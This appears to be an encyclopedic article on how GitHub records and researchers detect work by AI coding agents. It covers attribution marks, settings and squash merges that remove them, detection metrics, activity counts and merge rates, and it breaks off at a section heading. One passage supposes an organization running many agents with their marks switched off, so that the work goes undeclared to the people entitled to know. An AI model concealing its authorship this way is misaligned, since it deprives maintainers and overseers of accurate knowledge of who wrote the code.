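# Agent-authored pull requests, commits and bug reports on public code platforms

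## How code platforms record who wrote a change

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out software tasks in several steps, such as reading a code base, editing it, running the tests and submitting the result, with little human input. The first commercial products came out in 2024, and their work is now common on GitHub, the largest public site for storing code and developing it together. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, estimated that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. Some agent work is labelled, but some is submitted under a person's name and looks like any other change. What an outsider can learn about it depends on which facts the platform stores and who enters them.

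### From an instruction to a merge

When a developer asks an agent to repair a function that misreads dates, the instruction, or prompt, normally stays in the agent's session, on the developer's machine or the vendor's servers, and does not appear in the project's public record. One common exception is a task that the developer writes up as an issue (an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests) and assigns to the agent. The issue text is then the prompt, as Robbes and colleagues point out.

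The agent edits the files and makes a commit, which is one recorded change to the code base. With each commit, Git, the version-control program GitHub runs on, stores the state of the files, a pointer to the previous commit, a message, and two identities. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever entered it into the history. Each identity consists of a name, an email address and a time. Git takes the name and address from settings on the machine and doesn't check them.

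*Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025), a blog post, shows how to disclose the use of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Four lines in the agent's settings make "Claude Code" the author and committer of every commit, with an Anthropic email address. The same four lines accept any name. GitHub matches the address in a commit to its registered accounts and displays the account it finds, so a person who copies an agent's name and address can make their own code look like the agent's, and can just as easily make the agent's code look like their own.

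A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The signer's software computes it from the contents of the commit with a private key, and GitHub shows a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key on file. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before that, projects that accepted only signed commits could not use it. The badge shows only whose key signed the commit, so a developer who signs a commit that an agent wrote on their laptop gets the same badge as one who typed every line.

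Next, the developer or agent uploads the commit to a branch (a named parallel line of the code) and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the project's main code. The project's maintainers are the people with the right to accept it. The submitter chooses the title, description and branch name, but the platform records which account opened the pull request. GitHub identifies the account from the login credentials, so the submitter cannot simply type in a different one. The credentials don't show who is using the account, so when an agent works with a developer's credentials, GitHub records the pull request as the developer's.

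Reviewers then comment on the pull request, and GitHub records the account and time of each comment. If a maintainer accepts the pull request, GitHub also records who merged it and when.

Bug reports record less about who wrote them than code changes do. A public issue has an account, a time and some text, but no author field, branch or commit. Researchers who find a security flaw usually report it privately, by email or through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for valid reports), and the public sees the report only if someone publishes it. An agent's role is visible only if the agent files the report from its own account or the submitter mentions it.

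### Two ways in, and the marks each leaves

Agents open pull requests on GitHub either from their own bot accounts or from a developer's account. According to Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Copilot, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin use bot accounts, while Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and, in most cases, the agent in the AI code editor Cursor use the developer's account. Farrag collected 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests, and 53 percent of them were on pull requests opened from a developer's account. Project owners, members or collaborators had opened the pull requests that received 43 percent of the comments on Claude Code's work and 51 percent of those on Cursor's, compared with 1 percent for Copilot.

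*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) calls submission through a bot account "autonomous" and submission through a developer's own account "human-mediated". These terms can mislead, because the account shows how a change was submitted but very little about how closely anyone supervised it. A developer can steer a Copilot session with repeated follow-up prompts, and Claude Code can work unattended for hours and then submit under its user's login.

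On either route, an agent can be recognized by an attribution mark, which is any explicit sign that it took part. Agent work is a declared contribution if it carries such a mark or its submitter discloses the agent's role in some other way, and an undeclared contribution otherwise. The most common mark in a commit is a co-author line at the end of the message, which consists of "Co-authored-by", a name and an address. The table draws on the recognition rules that Farrag, Ghaleb, and Robbes and colleagues use.

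| Agent | Account that usually opens the pull request | Marks in commits | Marks in the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot's bot account | Copilot as author, the person as co-author, a signature, a link to the session log | Branch name beginning "copilot/" |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | Devin's account as author | Branch name beginning "devin/", a link to the Devin run |
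| Jules | Jules's bot account | Jules's account as author | Branch name beginning "jules/" |
| Claude Code | The developer's | Claude as co-author | "Generated with Claude Code", branch name beginning "claude/" |
| Codex | The developer's | An optional co-author line | Branch name beginning "codex/", a "codex" label, a link to the task |
| Cursor | Mostly the developer's | Cursor's agent as committer or co-author | Branch name beginning "cursor/" |

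Copilot leaves the most complete record of who wrote a change. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes commits with Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. The commits also link to a session log of the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, a feature GitHub introduced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). By default, anyone with access to the repository can open the log.

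For the other agents, the count depends heavily on where one looks. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they got about 2.1 million matches for branches with the Codex prefix and 305 for commits with the Codex email address. Claude Code showed the opposite pattern, with 2.7 million matches for commits carrying its usual address and some 20,700 for its branches. These are rough counts from a search page, but the gap is so wide that anyone who looks only at commits will miss nearly all of Codex's work. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7.8 million individual commits, left Codex out for this reason.

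A third kind of trace is found in the repository's files. Many agents read a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The presence of this file indicates that somebody set up an agent there at least once, but it doesn't show which changes the agent wrote. In more than 40 percent of the projects where Robbes and colleagues found some trace of an agent, there was none in the commits.

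### Settings, defaults and squash merges

Nearly all of these marks are optional. Anthropic's October 2025 documentation listed a setting that adds the Claude co-author line to commits and pull requests. It was on by default, and users could turn it off with one word. Codex's command-line version reads its co-author line from a configuration file, where an empty string removes it. The blog post *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) includes a sample configuration that keeps the line for automated runs and drops it for exploratory work. Cursor lets users and administrators turn its line off. Robbes and colleagues found that some developers skip the settings and use instruction files that forbid the agent from ever signing its commits.

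Tools also differ in which settings take precedence. Claude Code gives the highest priority to settings that an organization deploys to its machines, followed by options for a single session, a developer's private settings for one project, the settings a team shares in the repository, and finally the developer's general preferences. A team that wants every commit labeled can put that rule in its shared file, but any member can override it with private settings. An employer can impose a rule that no member can override, either to require labels or to remove them from all its developers' work.

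Defaults can produce false marks too. In the spring of 2026 Microsoft changed its code editor, Visual Studio Code, so that it would name Copilot as co-author whenever Copilot had edited the files; the release notes for Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* announce this as the new default. Developers soon found the line on commits for which they had not used Copilot at all. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, as reported in TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. One developer, quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, worried about appearing to use an AI tool that the employer had not approved. Horikawa and colleagues advise researchers to treat counts based on marks as a lower bound on agent activity. That is sound for most marks, but a count of Copilot co-author lines from those weeks could err in the other direction.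 (Their own count of Copilot commits relies on the author account, which avoids the problem.)

Merging can remove a mark that identifies an agent's work. Suppose the agent fixed the date function in six commits, each with a co-author line. Many maintainers prefer a tidy history and choose a squash merge, which combines the six into one new commit on the main branch. GitHub drafts a message for the new commit, and the maintainer can edit it before confirming. If the maintainer deletes the co-author line, the main history has no sign of the agent. The six original commits remain on the pull request's page, but a researcher who downloads only the main branch will not see them. Branch names, labels and pull request descriptions are not part of the commits, so a mark that exists only there will be missing from the main history unless someone copies it into a commit message. When a squash merge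 combines one agent-written commit with five human ones, the agent's co-author line may remain on the combined commit, and a reader can no longer tell which part it refers to.

Datasets built from these platforms have the same attribution gaps. AIDev, a public collection of agent and human pull requests on which much of the research relies, identifies Claude Code pull requests only by the text that Claude Code appends, so any without that text cannot be labeled as Claude Code's. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and found explicit agent identifiers in about 5 percent. The search could not detect agent pull requests whose identifiers had been removed.

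### Was AI used, which agent, under whose eye, and for whom

Arguments about a suspicious change tend to run together four questions that call for different evidence.

The most basic question is whether AI was used at all. A mark usually settles this, but its absence leaves the question open. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and the contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocomplete. The commits carried no mark, and nothing else in the public record shows which account is correct.

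A bot account or branch prefix normally identifies which agent did the work. However, several agents use generic files such as AGENTS.md, and Claude Code users can replace the co-author text with anything they like.

How closely a person supervised the agent is the hardest detail to recover. A commit holds the finished change, so it can look the same whether someone spent an hour carefully correcting the work or accepted it unread. Copilot's session logs help where they exist. Codex also keeps detailed traces and links to them from its pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues found that the links require a login to OpenAI's servers and are not open to the public.

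Copilot's commits list the person who started the task, and since June 2026 automatically generated release notes have credited that person alongside Copilot (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). When an agent works through a developer's own account, the commits list that account. In both cases the record identifies the person only by account name. It has no field for the person's employer, for who pays for the model, or for linking multiple accounts run by the same operator.

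### Measuring detection

When a change carries no mark of who wrote it, researchers try to recognize agent work from its content, and several measures describe how well they do. In an example set of 100 pull requests, agents wrote 10 and people wrote 90. The base rate, which is the share that belongs to the class the detector is meant to find, is 10 percent. The detector flags 17 of the 100, and agents wrote 8 of those 17.

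The detector's recall is the share of agent items it finds, 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Its false-positive rate is the share of human items it flags, 9 of 90, or 10 percent. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 8 of 17, or 47 percent. More than half of its flags are therefore wrong, despite its high recall and low false-positive rate.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

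precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If agents write only 10 of 1,000 pull requests, the same detector still finds 8 of those 10, but it also flags 99 of the 990 human ones, so its precision falls to about 7 percent.

Most detectors give each item a score, and the user picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random agent item scores higher than a random human one. The 10 agent and 90 human pull requests make 900 such pairs, and if the agent item scores higher in 765 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, a detector with a high AUC can still have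 poor precision. The best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.859, but with agents responsible for 5.9 percent of the commits, its precision was 0.332, so about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled human.

An organization could run many agents, switch off the marks that identify their work, and submit that work under ordinary accounts without telling the people entitled to know. Could anyone discover the undeclared program from its commits, pull requests and bug reports?

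## How much agent activity has been counted

The largest count of agent work so far appears in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly statistics on its own platform. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, agents opened about 110 million pull requests in September 2026, roughly six times the March total. Their share of all pull requests on GitHub rose from 17 percent to more than 40 percent over the same period.

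### What GitHub counts

According to Rojas, GitHub counts a pull request as started by an agent if a detectable agent wrote its first draft. The pull request still counts whatever happens afterwards, even if a developer throws out most of the draft during review. It apparently doesn't count if a developer writes the first version and an agent then takes over. A pull request that corrects one word counts as much as one that adds a thousand lines, so the figure isn't a share of code.

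Octoverse's activity totals generally include both public and private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). The article does not specify whether the agent share does too. It probably does, since trackers limited to public repositories count far fewer than 110 million agent pull requests in a month.

GitHub's percentages and totals also allow a rough estimate of the pull requests in which it detected no agent. The March agent count was a sixth of 110 million, or about 18 million. If that was 17 percent of the month's total, developers and bots opened some 108 million pull requests in March. The same calculation gives at most 275 million for September. Pull requests without a detected first draft by an agent thus rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, or to about 134 million if the September share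 was really 45 percent. These include people's own work, updates to software dependencies by ordinary bots, and work by agents that GitHub failed to recognize. Growth of half or more in six months is a lot for people working unaided, so some of it may well be undetected agent work, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

GitHub describes the figures as a lower bound because it cannot recognize some agents, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Более 40% запросов в GitHub делают ИИ-агенты* (2026). The rise steepened around June. EconoTimes reports that GitHub pointed to better models, a wider range of agent tools and more work running in the cloud, without singling out any of them. None of this coverage gives GitHub's rules for recognizing agents, so a reader can't tell whether those rules improved between March and September.

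Some of GitHub's other numbers come from its own product, Copilot, and should depend less on recognizing agents by identifying marks. According to NEWSru.co.il, 55 percent of Copilot's monthly users now use its agent features, up from 35 percent a year earlier, and use of the Copilot cloud agent grew by 230 percent. These numbers exclude Copilot's competitors, such as Claude Code and Codex.

Commits totaled 34.3 billion in the year to September 30, 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. The press coverage doesn't give the share made by agents, but it reports that among repositories created during the year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub treats this as a correlation. People who set up an agent in a new project may be the ones who already intend to work on it a lot.

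### AIDev, a collection of agent pull requests

Researchers outside GitHub can see only public repositories, and they have to identify agents by the traces they leave. Many of them use the AIDev dataset. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports that the dataset contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code), which 72,189 developers submitted to 116,211 repositories before August 1, 2025.

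For most of these pull requests, AIDev stores only basic facts such as the title, description, state and dates. It has the comments, reviews, individual commits and code changes for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, or 3.6 percent of the total. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). Studies that need to know what reviewers wrote are therefore limited to fairly popular projects, while most of the counted agent work took place in repositories that few people follow.

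According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), AIDev's May 2026 release added tables of task labels and human pull requests for comparison, but no new agent pull requests. GitHub's count for September 2026 alone is more than a hundred times AIDev's total.

The mix of agents has changed as well. Codex accounts for 87 percent of the pull requests in AIDev and Claude Code for about half a percent. The tracking site Amplifying (2026) counts agent-marked pull requests in public repositories. From May 11, 2026, it recorded a weekday average of 90,516 for Claude Code, 28,227 for Codex and 10,599 for Cursor. Part of the difference may come from how each project recognizes Claude Code, but AIDev's proportions are still a very poor guide to agent use in late 2026.

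### Four ways to search commits

Khosravani and Mockus counted commits instead. They used World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller sites, and links each commit to its author, files and project. They used three snapshots, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and merged copied repositories (forks) to avoid counting the same commit twice. They searched for four kinds of trace of agent activity and labeled 495 of the results by hand to measure precision.

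| Trace | Example, December 2024 | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands: 7,972 commits | 100% | 100% |
| Message text | Replit: 385,668 commits | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | Aider: 25,215 commits | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | Copilot: 92,276 projects | not measured | 92.0% |

The first method searches the author field of commits for a bot's email address. OpenHands, an open-source agent, commits under one such address. The researchers checked 92 matches in each of the later snapshots and judged all of them correct. However, Git accepts any address that a user types in, and the people who labeled the matches relied on the project's address and the commit message. They could confirm that a commit bore the agent's name but had no independent way to confirm that the agent wrote it.

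Commit messages reveal far more agent activity, but they are harder to search accurately. The search looks for fixed phrases and co-author lines, such as the "Generated by Replit" that the online coding service Replit adds to its commits. A pattern that is too loose includes human work. When Khosravani and Mockus searched for "codex", they got commits that merely mentioned a repository or data field of that name, so they switched to two stricter phrases. Their original Replit phrase was too strict and missed nearly everything, matching four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, only one of them correctly. After they added a second line that Replit uses, the count was 312,705. The December 2024 figure in the table comes from the original phrase, and they could not check it by hand because they had not kept the data.

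Some tools add a marker to the developer's name. Aider, a coding assistant, appends "(aider)", and the search found 355 developers with this suffix. Only four projects in the archive had an Aider configuration file, so a search for files would have missed nearly all of these developers. The precision figures for this method understate how well it works for Aider, because the sample of 38 in each snapshot included eight matches on the display name "Claude". In October 2025, all eight were incorrect and were the only errors in the sample. In April 2026, four of the eight were correct. The incorrect matches were mostly people named Claude.

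The last method is to search for files that configure an agent. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had Copilot's instruction file, while fewer than 0.5 percent of commits had a Copilot mark. In a hand check of 50 files from April 2026, 46 were genuine configuration files for the agent in question. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6 percent also had at least one commit with a Claude signature. The rest may have used Claude without leaving a mark, or may have added the file and never used Claude.

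The number of projects is a better measure of adoption than the number of files, because every edit to a file creates a new version. The April 2026 snapshot holds 888,177 occurrences of Claude configuration files, but one project alone had 5,820 distinct versions. Khosravani and Mockus also assign 134,810 occurrences of AGENTS.md to Codex, but other agents read that file too, so the count may include projects that don't use Codex.

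### Claude Code in commits, Codex in pull requests

Commit counts can vary widely with the search method, as they do for Claude Code. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Anthropic's address in the author field finds 28,154 commits, while a search for Claude's co-author line or the "Generated with Claude Code" notice finds about 844,000. The searches share 21,971 commits and together find 850,157, about 30 times as many as the author field alone. This combined count places Claude Code second among the agents in the census, behind Copilot's cloud agent with 1,127,201 commits; it would rank fifth on the author field alone.

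Khosravani and Mockus present this gap as evidence that researchers need several methods. But for Claude Code, the message search alone recovers 99 percent of the combined total, and the author search adds only some 6,000 commits. The gap arises because Claude Code normally lists the developer as author and itself as co-author, so a search of the author field misses most of its commits. Combining methods matters more for a census of many agents, because different agents leave identifying marks in different places.

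Leaving out Replit, 77.6 percent of the checked message matches from October 2025 were correct. The small pooled sample can't establish that this rate holds for Claude Code. If it does, about 655,000 of Claude Code's message matches are genuine, and the gap narrows slightly to a bit over twentyfold.

The pattern reverses for Codex, as a comparison of AIDev's pull requests with the October 2025 commit counts shows.

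| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The differences are too large to be explained by the columns' different periods, though AIDev's pull requests end in July 2025 and the commits continue into the autumn. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the differences to workflow. Codex and Cursor work in the cloud and submit pull requests, which maintainers then squash into a single commit that no longer names the agent, whereas Claude Code and Devin commit directly under their own signatures.

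Squash merging is probably only part of the reason. Copilot's cloud agent also delivers its work through pull requests, yet it has the highest commit count in the table. Unlike Codex, it names itself as the author of its commits. Codex does not sign its commits, so a squash merge had little to erase. Amplifying therefore counts Codex by pull requests, and AIDev can find it because its branch names begin with "codex/". GitHub's default message for a merge commit includes the branch name, but the phrases that Khosravani and Mockus searched for would not match it. Similarly, Claude Code's pull request count is low at least partly because AIDev misses any pull requests that lack the notice Claude Code appends.

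The two datasets hardly overlap even when compared by repository. For the months that AIDev covers, the commit search found 7,102 repositories with Claude Code activity, and AIDev had 1,915. AIDev lacks 79 percent of those 7,102 repositories. The commit search, in turn, found 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories. Only Devin, which leaves clear marks in both commits and pull requests, has many repositories (3,657) that appear in both datasets.

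Whether agents seem to mostly build features or mostly fix bugs can also depend on whether someone counts pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus sorted Devin's work by the labels in its pull request titles and commit messages. New features made up 45 percent of its pull requests but 21 percent of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27 percent of pull requests and 46 percent of commits. Because the agent is the same in both cases, they conclude that the way developers deploy it determines what kind of work it does. A simpler possible explanation is that a pull request for one new feature can contain several commits that fix its first version. The pull requests and commits also came from different repositories and periods.

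### Projects, commits and pull requests give different shares

Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 19 percent of projects had adopted agents by October 2025, counting a project as an adopter if it contained any agent trace. By February 21, 2026, 12.08 percent of a sample of 128,018 projects had agent files and a further 11.51 percent had other traces, for a total of nearly 24 percent. Because one trace is enough, a project with a single agent commit among thousands counts the same as one written entirely by an agent. All such estimates omit autocomplete tools, which leave no explicit trace in a repository.

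Agents' share of commits is much lower. Khosravani and Mockus found that it rose from 1.6 percent in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. These figures cover only the 315,426 projects with at least one agent commit, so the share across all projects must be lower.

Important shared software shows a similar rise. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), a blog post, covers 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages that the most other software depends on. Commits with a declared AI contribution rose from 0.48 percent of the total in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found a lower share, less than 1 percent, in fifteen large projects in the first half of 2026. The blog post's figure for the same six months was 4.13 percent. O'Grady searched for two kinds of mark of AI use and the blogger for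 four, but the projects also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from each difference. Large, long-established projects may accept less agent work, or their contributors may disclose it less often.

Agents' measured share is highest for pull requests. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that, across a million repositories, 2 percent of pull requests had an agent as co-author in October 2025 and 10 percent did in May 2026. Amplifying found agent marks on 32.5 percent of the public pull requests it sampled up to September 27, 2026, close to GitHub's figure for that month. In Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), with data up to October 31, the share was 21 percent. The drop seems to reflect changes in the sample or in how often agents leave marks, since developers are unlikely to have cut their agent use by a third in five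 weeks. Any single figure from this tracker is therefore rough.

These percentages measure different things, so they could both be true. By late 2026, agents could have been starting two-fifths of GitHub's pull requests while declared agent work made up about a twentieth of the commits in widely used packages.

### How far the counts are lower bounds

Most people who publish such counts call them minimums. Amplifying gives the usual reasons: outsiders can't see private repositories, and squash merges remove attribution, which teams can also turn off.

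Private work may be the largest missing part. Amplifying's weekday and weekend averages for six agents since mid-May add up to about 4.1 million public pull requests a month. GitHub's figure for September, 110 million, is more than 25 times as high. Part of the gap may arise because Amplifying's average includes earlier, quieter weeks and GitHub may recognize agents that the tracker can't. But their shares for September, 40 percent and 32.5 percent, are close despite the gap in totals, as one would expect if most of GitHub's pull requests, by both agents and people, are in private repositories.

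Even for public code, the archives are incomplete. World of Code had 850,157 Claude Code commits in its October 2025 snapshot, while a GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues that month returned 2.7 million matches for Claude's usual email address. Search counts are rough and World of Code merges forks, but the archive evidently held only a minority of the commits with that address. Khosravani and Mockus acknowledge that World of Code picks up recent commits late. They attribute an apparent halving of both agent and human commits in April 2026 to incomplete data for that month.

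The amount of unmarked agent activity is harder to estimate. Louis Abraham sorted GitHub pull requests since 2025 into eight groups by word frequency, and hrbrmstr (2026) quoted his summary on Mastodon. One group first appeared in 2026, and by July it made up 45 percent of the pull requests attributed to humans. Users of coding agents will recognize its typical words. This is consistent with a great deal of unmarked agent work but does not measure it. A developer can write the code and have a chatbot write the description, and people pick up phrases from the tools they use. Without a set of pull requests whose true authors are known, nobody can say how much of that 45 percent involved an agent.

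A count of marks is a lower bound on agent activity only if the search returns fewer false matches than the number of agent items it misses. This is very likely true for agent work as a whole, because so much of it is private or unmarked. It can be untrue for a single tool in a single period, as with Visual Studio Code's false Copilot co-author lines.

Minimum counts for each agent also don't produce a reliable ranking. By November 30, 2026, Amplifying had attributed 225.8 million items to 22 agents, 83 percent of them to Claude Code. The total mixes commits with pull requests because Codex has to be counted by its pull requests. Claude Code signs its work by default, while work done with agents inside a code editor often appears under the developer's name alone, so the 83 percent reflects both how many people use Claude Code and how consistently it signs.

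Two counts can each be a correct minimum and still exaggerate the growth between them, or hide some of it, if the proportion of agent activity detected changes. Suppose agents had started half of all pull requests in both March and September, and GitHub had recognized 34 percent of those agent pull requests in March and 80 percent in September. The measured share would have risen from 17 to 40 percent with no change in agent use. This example is hypothetical, since agents improved a great deal over those months and developers used them more. The snapshots of World of Code have a similar problem, because each one covers more repositories than the last. Khosravani and Mockus advise readers to treat the differences between snapshots as coarse upper limits on growth, even though each count is a minimum.

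## What happens to pull requests opened by declared agents

Studies of labeled agent pull requests usually exclude those still open and count every closure without a merge as a rejection. By this measure, developers merged about three-fifths of the agent pull requests that closed in popular repositories in the first seven months of 2025. The share ranges from under a third to almost three-quarters, depending on the agent, the task and the project.

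### Merge rates by agent

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,799 closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all opened before August 2025 in repositories with at least 500 stars. Developers merged 6,179 of them, or 63 percent. The paper calls this sample "human-reviewed" because it excludes pull requests on which only bots had commented. The sample still includes pull requests that someone closed without any comment, so "human-reviewed" overstates how much recorded human attention they got.

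*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful. Its sample has 1,105 closed pull requests by six agents, up to October 24, 2025, in repositories with more than 100 stars. Developers merged 57 percent of them. The table gives both studies' merge rates, with the number of closed pull requests in parentheses.

| Agent | All tasks, to July 2025 (Peralta and colleagues) | Performance fixes, to October 2025 (Qi and colleagues) |
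|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71% (3,989) | 73% (408) |
| Cursor | 71% (788) | 42% (89) |
| Claude Code | 61% (213) | 73% (51) |
| Copilot | 59% (1,429) | 50% (397) |
| Devin | 54% (3,380) | 30% (145) |
| Jules | not included | 73% (15) |

Neither column reliably ranks the agents by skill. Cursor is level with Codex in one and far behind it in the other, while Claude Code moves in the opposite direction, though its sample is small.

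The overall merge rate also depends on which agents and developers a study includes. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) reports that 72 percent of 9,427 closed pull requests, collected up to August 1, 2025, were merged. The study excluded Devin and included only developers who had opened pull requests before 2025. Excluding Devin from Peralta and colleagues' sample raises its rate from 63 to 68 percent, which accounts for about half the difference between the two studies.

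Studies also disagree on how much agent work is merged unchanged. According to Qi and colleagues, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), who studied only Claude Code, found that developers merged most of its pull requests but revised nearly half of those first. Cynthia and colleagues put the share accepted without modification at 74 percent on average. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers asked for changes or added their own commits in only 15 percent. The figures probably differ partly because the studies count different people's edits. For example, a developer may tidy up an agent's work on their own branch, which modifies it without a reviewer intervening.

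None of these merge rates covers anything after October 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then and open far more pull requests, so the rates may be quite different now.

### Human pull requests in the same repositories

People and agents can be compared fairly only when they submit to the same maintainers. Qi and colleagues collected every pull request opened between January and June 2025 in five repositories that received many from both people and agents. After removing pull requests that were opened by ordinary bots or written by AI from the human group, they had 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, and 953 human ones. Developers merged 41 percent of the agent pull requests and 80 percent of the human ones, and the gap appeared in all five repositories. In a separate set of 358 closed performance fixes, from repositories with both kinds of author, the merge rates were 40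 percent for agents and 79 percent for people.

The difference in merge rates arises at the approval step. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agent pull requests and 53 percent of the human ones. Once approved, both kinds were merged about 95 percent of the time. Without an approval, 12 percent of the agent pull requests were merged, compared with 61 percent of the human ones. The human rate was higher mostly because people with merge rights merged their own work. In the airbyte repository, other people approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but 152 were merged.

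Qi and colleagues point out that agents and people have similar merge rates, at 39 and 35 percent, if one counts only merges by somebody other than the author. This doesn't show equal treatment, because once a person merges their own change, nobody else can merge it, and reviewers might well have accepted many of those changes if asked. The lower approval rate for agent work is harder to dismiss.

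One case in the crewAI repository comes close to an experiment. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that, according to the pull request's description, duplicated text in a prompt. The maintainer's account posted an AI-written review, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

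Projects were merging pull requests from bots less often than those from people years before the first commercial coding agents. Wyrich and colleagues (2021) found that projects merged 37 percent of bots' pull requests and 73 percent of people's.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation between agents follows from whose account opens the pull request. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally submit under the account of the developer using them, who often has the right to merge. In Qi and colleagues' sample, the developer who submitted the pull request also merged it in 81 percent of Codex's merges, 95 percent of Cursor's and 84 percent of Claude Code's. Copilot, Devin and Jules use bot accounts, so someone else always has to merge their pull requests. Codex's merge rate therefore partly measures how often developers accept work they requested themselves.

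Of 306 such self-merges, 209 happened within an hour of the pull request opening, and nearly all of those have no human comments. The owner of an audio library, for instance, had Codex write a 19-line change to store some data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it, and merged it after four minutes. But the new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so drawing from decoded audio still recalculates the data every time.

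Projects were much more likely to merge fixes from accounts already involved in them. They merged 77 percent of fixes from accounts that GitHub lists as the repository's owner, 51 percent of those from earlier contributors, and 3 of 48 from accounts with no previous link to the project. Most of those 48 came from Copilot or Devin accounts in repositories that had never merged anything from them.

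The repository's past treatment of agents predicts the outcome better than any property of the fix that Qi and colleagues measured. For each fix, they calculated the share of the repository's earlier agent pull requests that had been merged. Developers merged 33 percent of new fixes where that share was 40 percent or less, 57 percent where it was in the middle range, and 84 percent where it was above about 90 percent. The number of earlier merges shows a similar pattern. Acceptance was 37 percent in repositories where the agent had never opened a pull request, 31 percent where it had opened some but none had been merged, and 70 percent where at least 20 had been merged.

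The data can't establish whether maintainers learn to trust an agent, because a project whose maintainers liked agents from the start would show the same pattern. Where developers merge their own agents' work, the past rate also partly reflects their own habits.

Merged fixes changed a median of 90 lines, compared with 159 for rejected ones, but size made no detectable difference within Codex's work alone or Devin's. Deletions made up 26 percent of changed lines in merged fixes and 15 percent in rejected ones, a difference that held for the three largest agents. Fixes that rewrite existing code in place are merged more often than fixes that add a new cache or helper module next to it. The most-starred third of repositories merged 44 percent of fixes, compared with 64 percent for the least-starred third.

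Task type probably affects merge rates too, but comparing studies is a poor way to measure this because their samples also differ in repositories and months. Devin's merge rate is 24 percentage points lower for performance fixes than for all tasks, while Codex's is about the same for both. Merge rates for performance fixes also differed clearly by type of software, with 68 percent merged in libraries and 40 percent in build tools.

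Changing tests as part of a fix made no detectable difference to acceptance. Of the fixes that changed tests, 55 percent were accepted, compared with 58 percent of those that didn't. Rejected fixes had much longer descriptions overall, but only because Copilot and Devin write long descriptions and Codex writes short ones. The difference disappeared when fixes by the same agent were compared.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a pull request would be merged, using information available when it was opened. The best models scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The inputs included each repository's stars and forks, and the researchers describe splitting their data by outcome, without keeping all of a repository's pull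 requests on the same side of the split. The high scores may therefore reflect differences in how often repositories merge pull requests, and not only the text and shape of each request.

### Most rejections come without a reason

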